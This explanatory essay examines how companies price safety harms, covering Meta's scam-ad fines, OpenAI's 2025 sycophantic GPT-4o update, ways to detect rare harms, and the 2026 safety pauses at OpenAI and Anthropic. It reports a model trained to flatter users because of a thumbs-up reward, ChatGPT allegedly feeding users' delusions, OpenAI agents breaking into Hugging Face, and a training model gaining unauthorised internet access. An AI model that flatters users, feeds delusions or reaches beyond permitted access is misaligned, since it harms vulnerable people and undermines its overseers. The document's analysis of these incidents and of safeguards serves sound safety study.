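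The Commission can fine Meta up to 6% of its yearly worldwide revenue. WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* puts that revenue at more than $200 billion for 2025, so the maximum fine is over $12 billion. That is at least twelve times what Meta had expected to pay and well above the $7 billion a year it earned from high-risk scam advertisements. If Meta repeated its 2024 comparison with a fine of that size, removing more of these advertisements could look cheaper. But the European maximum doesn't rise with each advertisement, as Taiwan's fine does, so Meta would have a strong reason to do enough to satisfy the Commission and little financial reason to do more.

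## ChatGPT's flattering update: when the harm is not on the scorecard

Meta's staff had estimated how many scam advertisements users saw and how much money those advertisements made. OpenAI had no such figure for the harm its April 2025 update to ChatGPT might do. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged their anger. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means seeking a person's approval at the expense of honest or useful answers. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

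### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI explained the episode in two articles, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that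 together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights can make training encourage flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores two points more than an honest one on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and one point less on the main signal. If the ratings make up 20% of the total and the main signal 80%, flattery changes the score by 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so training discourages it. At 40% and 60%, the change is +0.2 and training encourages it. The weights determine how much a gain in one quality of an answer offsets a loss in another, and OpenAI had in effect given too much weight to a thumbs-up.

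Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. Its safety tests mostly checked whether malicious users could get help from the model. OpenAI also measured some kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. The only doubts came from some of the experts who chat with each model before launch, who said its behaviour felt slightly off.

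None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch review. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease, and it decided to launch the update.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

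OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or an expert's opinion. It added sycophancy tests to its launch review, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned early trials with volunteers for some updates.

### Daily visits and a known flatterer

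Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that by April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had also become an important measure of success at OpenAI. They drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate updates, and the one that staff called HH did best in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

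The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true, because a team can discuss a problem that the formal review does not cover. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI overruled a fairly specific warning.

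OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It had test scores for those improvements but none for flattery. Users had quickly noticed the problem with HH, the version OpenAI withdrew, because its praise was absurd and extended even to a mocking proposal for a café serving soggy cereal. A quick rollback works well for faults that users complain about, but users who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it.

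The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Reporters can't calculate a rate from these cases, because they don't know how many others they missed or how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

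OpenAI released a less flattering model, GPT-5, in August 2025, and outside experts found it safer. The company also began looking for signs of distress in users. In a sample of conversations, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people. But in October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on February 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

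MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge agreed in February to combine the early stages of 12 suits against OpenAI. By December there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that GPT-4o was a defective product. Their complaint covers much more than the withdrawn update, which was in use for only a few days. Stein-Erik Soelberg, for example, killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, OpenAI blamed misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

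State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. The states' allegations remain unproven. In a statement reprinted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users that many rivals lack.

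### A price with nothing to multiply

Suppose OpenAI had posted a price of $100,000 for each user whom ChatGPT pushes into a mental health crisis. It could have estimated the cost of withholding HH by multiplying the extra daily visits in the A/B test by what a visit earns. At a cost of $20 million, the team should have withheld HH if it would cause more than 200 crises. But nobody had estimated the number of crises, so HH would have passed no matter how high the price was.

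Users liked the flattery, so thumbs-up ratings and return visits misleadingly showed it as an improvement. If OpenAI had put an accurate price on everything it measured, the case for launching HH would have looked even stronger.

A unit of flattery is also hard to define. Telling people to trust their instincts is harmless if they are choosing a sofa and dangerous if they believe their family is spying on them. The damage may also build up over weeks. In a study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often.

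With an explicit price, the team could still have worked out how small an effect mattered. Two hundred crises among 500 million users is one per 2.5 million, a rate far too low for an ordinary product test to detect.

### Rewarding half of a job

A price can also make an unmeasured harm worse by drawing staff away from work on it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their time between tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

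The simplest version needs little algebra. Suppose a product team will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how it divides them. It spends *t*₁ hours increasing the number of users and *t*₂ hours looking for harms that nobody has defined yet. The company can measure the first task but not the second. Both are vital, so the value of the team's work is

V = *t*₁ × *t*₂.

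If the company pays the team a fixed salary, it can ask for 20 hours of growth work and 20 hours of looking for harm, which makes V 400. Suppose it adds a bonus of *a* dollars for each hour's worth of growth. Every hour the team moves from looking for harm to growth then raises its pay by *a* without extra work, so it moves all of them. Even if the bonus persuades the team to work 50 hours instead of 40, *t*₂ is zero, so V is 50 × 0 = 0. The company does best with no bonus, even if it can measure growth perfectly.

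Most people would not abandon a task they care about for a small bonus. In a milder version, each extra hour on growth takes *k* hours from the search for harm. Let *b*₁ be the value to the company of one more hour on growth, and *b*₂ the value of one more hour on the search. As the bonus rises, the team adds hours of growth until the last one is as tiresome as the bonus is attractive, so that hour costs the team *a* in effort. The company and the team together gain *b*₁ from it and lose *a* in effort and *kb*₂ in neglected work. The best bonus is the one at which the gain and the losses balance:

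*a* = *b*₁ − *kb*₂.

If an hour of growth is worth $1,000, an hour of searching is worth $800, and each hour of growth displaces half an hour of searching, the best bonus is $600. If searching is worth $2,000 an hour, the best bonus is zero. If searching is worth more than that, the best bonus is negative, and the company should discourage work on growth. Holmstrom and Milgrom's full formula makes the bonus smaller if the measure is noisy and workers dislike risk.

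The result depends on the tasks competing for time. If they help each other, *k* is negative and a bonus for one increases effort on the other. For example, a team that builds better tools for reading conversations could use them both to improve the product and to find harm.

The Times's reporting does not show that OpenAI tied anyone's pay to daily visits. But promotion, praise and permission to launch are rewards too, and the argument applies to all of them. It also applies within safety work. If a company posts prices for deleted data and wrongful refusals and judges teams by the total, a team has a reason to stop looking for harms that have no price, so even accurate prices could leave users worse off.

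Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, with steadier pay. OpenAI had something like this arrangement, and it partly worked, because the Model Behavior team noticed what the A/B tests missed. But the launch was a single decision, and the team with numbers won. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that when employers can't measure an activity well enough to reward it, they can restrict what workers do instead, which supports using launch rules for harms like sycophancy.

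### How many users a test needs

OpenAI could have tried to measure the harm itself. Suppose reviewers read the conversations of 3,000 users and find no case in which ChatGPT told someone to stop taking prescribed medicine. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing:

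(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For the 3,000 users, the upper limit is one in 1,000, so up to 500,000 of 500 million users could still receive the dangerous advice.

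Other harms, such as psychosis, happen with or without a chatbot, so OpenAI would have to compare two groups. If the rates in the groups are *p* and *q*, the number of users needed in each is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)².

The 7.85 reflects the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table shows what is needed to detect a doubling.

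| Rate with the old version | Rate with the new version | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10,000 | 14 in 10,000 | 34,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 million | 23.5 million |

The top row uses OpenAI's later estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Two groups of 34,000 would have made up fewer than one in 7,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, so OpenAI had more than enough users to detect a doubling. It didn't detect one or rule one out because it wasn't looking for these signs.

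Looking for them would have been harder than it appears from the table. If software reads the conversations of 10,000 users and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones, it will flag about 100 healthy users along with seven real cases. If the real cases double, the total number of flags rises only from about 107 to 114, and each group in the trial needs more than 350,000 users to detect the increase. The trial would also have to last for weeks if the harm takes weeks to develop.

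An A/B test could not detect the 200 crises in the pricing example. To detect one extra case in 2.5 million against a background rate of 7 in 10,000, OpenAI would need about 69 billion users in each group, roughly eight times the world's population.

In every row of the table, the trial needs about 24 cases in the old version's group and 47 in the new one's. If the cases are suicides, the company would have to let about 23 more people die to confirm that the new version is dangerous. No company could justify that trial, so companies have to rely on weaker evidence for the worst harms.

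### Testing for flattery instead of harm

A company could measure the flattery instead of the harm. Testers might show a model the same weak business plan twice, once as a stranger's and once as the user's own, and count how often it praises only the user's. This proxy measure needs hundreds of conversations instead of millions of users, and a test like it would probably have caught HH. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some experts were astonished that OpenAI had none.

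A test for flattery would not have given OpenAI a measure of harm to put a price on, because nobody knows how many more people will have a crisis if flattering answers rise from 20% to 30%. A company can still refuse to launch any model that scores above 20%, but the choice of 20% is a judgement.

Proxies also tend to get worse once a company trains its models on them. A thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, so the buttons were useful as a check. When OpenAI made them part of the reward, the model could raise its score by flattering people as well as by helping them. Similarly, a model trained on a test for sycophancy might learn to be frank in short exchanges that resemble the test but still flatter someone who has been talking to it for hours. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory helped test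 GPT-5, found that the model gave good advice on particular conditions but missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. A company can reduce this problem by keeping some tests away from the people who train the model and writing new ones often.

If OpenAI had required only that each update be no more flattering than the last, it would have compared HH with GG, which was already too flattering. A series of small increases in flattery could also pass such a test every time. A test for sycophancy would not detect other harms, including those that nobody has thought of.

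### Letting experts block a launch

People can notice a problem before anyone has defined it, as the Model Behavior team did. Under the rules that OpenAI adopted in May 2025, their unease could have been enough to stop HH's release. Waiting another week to investigate would have done OpenAI little harm, because it already had a working model.

One success is weak evidence that such experts are reliable. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they object to half of all updates, letting them block launches would hold up many releases, and managers would soon look for ways around them. The experts can also miss things. OpenAI says that they spend significant time with each new model before launch, yet GG reached users in March. Either the experts did not object to it or OpenAI released it anyway.

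A company such as OpenAI could test how well its experts forecast by asking them, before every launch, to write down the chance that it will have to withdraw the update within a month. After 50 launches, it could check whether it had withdrawn about 30% of the updates given a 30% chance. This would work better for embarrassing faults than for rare tragedies, which may never show up in the record.

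Experts who work for the company also feel its commercial pressures. They can block an update more easily in a quiet month than during a Code Orange. And like any safety group with a veto, they don't bear the consequences of the delay. A company could limit these problems by letting experts stop a launch for a week on their own authority and requiring senior managers to decide after that.

### Assuming the worst plausible rate

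If a company must have a number, it can use the highest plausible rate of harm instead of its best guess. None of the 3,000 users' conversations contained dangerous medical advice, so the rule of three puts the upper limit at 500,000 affected users out of 500 million. At a posted price of $100 per affected user, the team would have to count $50 million against the update. This at least stops the team from entering zero. It also gives them a reason to test more, because finding no cases among 30,000 users would cut the charge to $5 million.

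But the charge depends on how much the team has tested, not on how dangerous the model is. A safe model and a dangerous one get the same $50 million charge if neither has produced a case among 3,000 users. If there are still no cases, a model that 30,000 people have tried will look ten times as safe as one that 3,000 have tried, even if it is more dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such comparisons can be incoherent. It also warns that when a harm requires several things to go wrong, multiplying the upper limits for each step gives a result much more pessimistic than any single limit.

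*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". On this view, the analyst should combine the test with everything else the company knows. Suppose the company's past experience is equivalent to seeing one case in 10,000 users. Adding 3,000 users without a case gives an estimate of one in 13,000, or about 38,000 users out of 500 million, and the charge falls from $50 million to $3.8 million. This estimate is a better basis for a decision if the past experience is relevant and properly recorded. In April 2025, OpenAI's experience with flattery came from earlier versions of GPT-4o. At least one of those had also been too flattering, and OpenAI had not measured the harm it did, so a candid estimate based on that record could still have been far too low.

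## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: large safety costs without a stated price

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured flattery in April 2025, but AI developers have written rules in advance for the dangers they fear most, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These rules are usually called frontier safety frameworks. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave up weeks of training, months of sales and a lot of computing power for safety, partly under those rules and partly because their leaders judged it necessary. Both companies have described these sacrifices, but neither appears to have published how much risk it removed in return, so outsiders can't tell how much either gives up for a given reduction in risk.

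### Thresholds and sign-off

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's largest safety decisions depend on two thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends the safeguards but has no veto. Top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

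The thresholds cover only some dangers. To qualify under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI met these criteria. OpenAI put models that undermine their own safeguards or copy themselves without permission on a separate list for research. Such criteria make the thresholds workable, but they can exclude a severe danger because nobody yet knows how to measure it.

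Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Like the nuclear rule "as low as reasonably achievable", this standard doesn't define when staff can stop adding safeguards.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. A posted price would sometimes lead to the same decision, because withholding a dangerous model prevents less harm once people can get a similar one elsewhere. But a rival's release also makes waiting more expensive, since customers leave. Staff using a posted price would count that cost openly, whereas under OpenAI's clause it isn't supposed to justify weaker safeguards.

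Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the model for many of these frameworks. Under it, Anthropic tests its AI models for dangerous capabilities and applies stricter safeguards as those capabilities grow. Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes several features that such policies share, including conditions for halting development, oversight and a procedure for updating the policy.

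Anthropic's procedure for updating its safety policy has caused trouble. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude 4 Opus under the third level without keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current version contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered tests to give early warning of that level, which were missing. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in its main list of revisions. A company could also change a stated price, but staff would notice a cut from $50,000 to $20,000 more easily than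 a change in a definition.

Vague wording also matters outside the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, notes that lawmakers increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account. Companies may respond by writing separate documents for the law. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a California law and kept another for its real decisions. OpenAI also has two frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements, and the company says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. There can be good reasons to keep two frameworks, since the law may lag behind what a company knows, but a team pricing a catastrophe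 would need to know which definition applied.

It is also unclear who can halt work. In September 2026, Sam Altman acknowledged that the older frameworks focused more on releasing finished models than on developing them, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a newer process that requires a safety review before each stage, from research to use by employees to public release. The company's advisory group "may" review these decisions, but OpenAI doesn't specify which ones the group must review.

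OpenAI is much clearer about emergencies. If its monitoring raises the most serious type of alert, OpenAI notifies its safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The teams make this decision locally, but they don't weigh the cost of stopping. For routine work, OpenAI uses a permit instead of a price. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which AI agents act must be linked to an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough.

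### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's costs rose sharply after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It immediately stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. On August 7 it received test results for Astra, a model it had not yet released. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

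OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a dollar figure.

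The threshold seems to explain only part of this. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, and that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on July 30, a week before the Astra results, that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's leaders therefore chose some of the cost, which reveals more about their priorities than a pause they had promised in advance.

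A second pause came in September. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that a model in training gained limited access to the internet on September 20, and that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI later acknowledged that the pause hurt it competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The company also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, probably describes the same model when it reports that OpenAI abandoned the launch of Astra's successor in September because the model did worse on safety tests.

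Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company also paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint so that the engineers could work on protecting its systems.

The best figure OpenAI has published is for monitoring, which it estimates needs about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Monitoring's share of the company's total computing power is smaller. If monitored work took up a third of the total, monitoring would take nearly 7%. If that work cost $100 million a month in chips and electricity, monitoring would cost another $20 million. The cost would be $40 million if customers would have paid that much to use the chips that monitoring takes up. OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for this overhead.

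The 20% is also an average, and OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between jobs. Yet once a model is sufficiently capable, OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. This rule would make a team monitor a job that is unlikely to cause harm even if monitoring added 50% to its cost, and could let a team with a less capable model skip monitoring that added only 2%. With a posted price, both teams could choose better if they could estimate the harm that monitoring would prevent. OpenAI has good reason not to rely on such estimates for a model that might escape and attack other companies.

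Altman also said that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to monitoring and to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. The remark, reprinted by thezvi, doesn't give a share or an amount. That omission matters because of an earlier pledge, though even a percentage is of little use unless someone can check it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team called Superalignment 20% of the computing power it had secured, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never kept the promise. Jan Leike, who had led the team, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five people familiar with its work supported that account.

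### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's longest delay in 2026 was to its Mythos models, which it had in February but did not make generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the delay was one of nine costly safety decisions Amodei listed in reply to a critic. Another was to make the safeguards against biological weapons so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

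When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. But in the prospectus for its share offering, filed on October 26 and quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently decided to delay training a new model "for more than a month". It also warned investors that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

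Amodei announced the delay publicly on November 30. Anthropic would begin pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, in January instead of November, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

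METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic's six-week delay equals about twelve weeks of progress at the 2025 pace. This probably overstates the progress Anthropic gave up, since its researchers can keep improving existing models while they wait. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, during the delay.

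Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though research on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so the company loses only the extra work the new one would have made possible. That is about a day and a half of research if the new model would make them 10% faster, and the full two weeks if it would make them twice as fast. The loss therefore grows as models improve, and the benefit of the safeguard presumably does too.

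### A filter that became cheaper

Anthropic has published unusually precise figures on the drawbacks of its misuse classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (early 2025) increased the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) reported about 1% extra computing power and a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version.

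Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and spends $1 million answering them. Suppose also that leadership has posted a price of $5 for each wrongful refusal.

| Daily cost of the filter | Early 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | $237,000 | $10,000 |
| Refusals at $5 each | $190,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $427,000 | $35,000 |

If the filter stops 100 dangerous answers a day, the cost of stopping each one has fallen from $4,270 to $350. A company with a posted price of $1,000 per dangerous answer would have rejected the first version and adopted the second. The totals are slightly too high because some of the refused requests may have been dangerous, but that hardly affects the comparison.

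The example also shows a danger of treating the rejection of a safeguard as final. Within a year, engineers cut the filter's cost to about a twelfth. A threshold that required a filter in 2025, even an expensive one, would have given them a strong reason to do that work. A price could also have encouraged it, but only if someone was responsible for improving safeguards that had just been rejected.

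OpenAI wants to measure similar costs for its own research agents. One of its job advertisements refers to a "safety–productivity tradeoff" and says the new employee will measure and reduce harmful actions that safeguards miss, harmless actions that they block, the burden of approvals, and delay. These are nearly all the quantities a team would need to use a posted price. The advertisement doesn't state how many blocked harmless actions OpenAI would accept to stop one harmful action.

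### Checking the delays

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when training begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. The 14-day wait has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and which counts as research that makes models more capable, and it has not promised to publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

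The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement to investors, and Anthropic had little to gain by inventing a reason why its next model would be late. Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. But "more than a month" doesn't establish how much later the model will be, or whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November. Large projects often slip for ordinary reasons, and a company that was going to be late would be tempted to attribute the delay to its concern for safety.

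Anthropic's share price also doesn't show how much investors thought the delay cost. The shares rose by 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, but the prospectus had disclosed the delay earlier, so the price probably already reflected it. Tech Trenches also points out that a major stock index was adding Anthropic at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares.

Outside evaluators could check some of this. Anthropic has begun to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and METR spent more than two months there between August and October. Someone with that access could confirm that an earlier schedule existed without publishing it, and could examine a sample of jobs from the 14-day wait. Mowshowitz considers the commitment excellent but says the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, because they have to protect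 trade secrets. Trade secrecy is a real obstacle, but it applies less to a start date than to training methods.

Amodei answers the critics mainly by pointing to Anthropic's record. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission, though he admits many mistakes. In the same essay, he accepts that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution and calls for independent testing required by law, which largely concedes the critics' point about verification. Altman has defended OpenAI's slower pace as "well worth this cost".

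As with Anthropic, outsiders know about OpenAI's costs mostly from the company itself, though the Wall Street Journal's report of the abandoned launch gives some independent support. Both companies' accounts are probably accurate in outline, but they are much less useful for working out a price, which requires knowing the size of the cost.

### Dividing the cost by the risk

In principle, anyone can infer a price from a past decision. If a company accepted a cost of *C* dollars to lower the chance of a catastrophe by Δ*p*, its implied price for one catastrophe is

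*C* / Δ*p*.

Suppose Anthropic's six-week delay cost it $3 billion. This figure is only an illustration, and so are the risk reductions below.

| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Implied price of one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $300 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $30 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $300 trillion |

The implied value of avoiding a catastrophe varies a thousandfold across the table, although the cost is the same in every row. At $9 million per death, the figure that American regulators use, it is equivalent to about 33,000 lives in the first row and 33 million in the last. The first value would make Anthropic look reckless, and the last would make it look extremely cautious. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which is compatible with any row. If the cost could also be anywhere between $300 million and $3 billion,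 the range becomes ten-thousandfold.

Even with both numbers, the division wouldn't give the exact price. Accepting a safeguard shows only that a company values the benefit at least as much as the cost. To find an upper limit, an outsider needs a safeguard the company turned down. Suppose each week of delay costs $500 million, the sixth week lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, and a seventh would lower it by 1 in 20,000. If Anthropic stops after six weeks, its price is between $5 trillion and $10 trillion. The early weeks may have reduced the risk much more, so dividing the total cost by the total reduction could give too low a price.

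Some decisions reveal even less about price. When OpenAI promised in 2025 to require safeguards during development at the Critical threshold, it did not yet know which model would reach that level or what a pause would cost. To the extent that the promise caused the August pause, OpenAI was keeping its word rather than weighing the cost of that pause against the risk from that model. Its earlier choice of where to set the threshold might reveal a price.

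Safeguards also benefit the companies themselves. Anthropic told investors that it was delaying training partly to protect its model from theft, which would be a severe commercial loss. If $1 billion of the $3 billion was worth spending to avoid that loss alone, only the remaining $2 billion counts as a price paid for everyone else's safety. OpenAI also had a legal reason to improve its security after the Hugging Face attack.

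The size of Δ*p* also depends on what other companies do. Holding Mythos back gave defenders four months to prepare, but the benefit was smaller if attackers could get the same abilities elsewhere. Tech Trenches says an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. This suggests that the delay only postponed the danger. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited, but nobody has published how many of these Anthropic's partners repaired before June.

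The cost of a delay also depends on whether rivals delay. Axios describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer that everyone slow down but each loses ground by slowing down alone. A delay that would cost Anthropic $3 billion if it waited alone might cost it $1 billion if OpenAI and Google waited too. That may be why Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, though Anthropic has imposed only 14 days on itself. A company with a single, consistent price would also accept a longer wait if waiting cost less, so the difference isn't necessarily hypocrisy.

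Outsiders could learn more by comparing two safeguards against the same danger, because they would not need to know the absolute risk. Suppose a $1 billion delay reduces the chance that someone steals a model by twice as much as $50 million of better network security. The delay then costs $500 million for each reduction in risk that network security provides for $50 million, whether that reduction is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. A company that accepted the delay but did not pay for the network security made a mistake, whatever value it puts on preventing theft. OpenAI and Anthropic could look for such mistakes now, before they agree on the value of a catastrophe.

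The division also works for small, frequent harms like those in OpenAI's job advertisement. Suppose a stricter setting blocks 500 more harmless actions by research agents each week, and each block wastes $40 of an engineer's time. If the setting also stops two more harmful actions a week, the company is paying $20,000 a week, or $10,000 per harmful action stopped. The company can count both kinds of blocked action from its own records, and count them again the following week.

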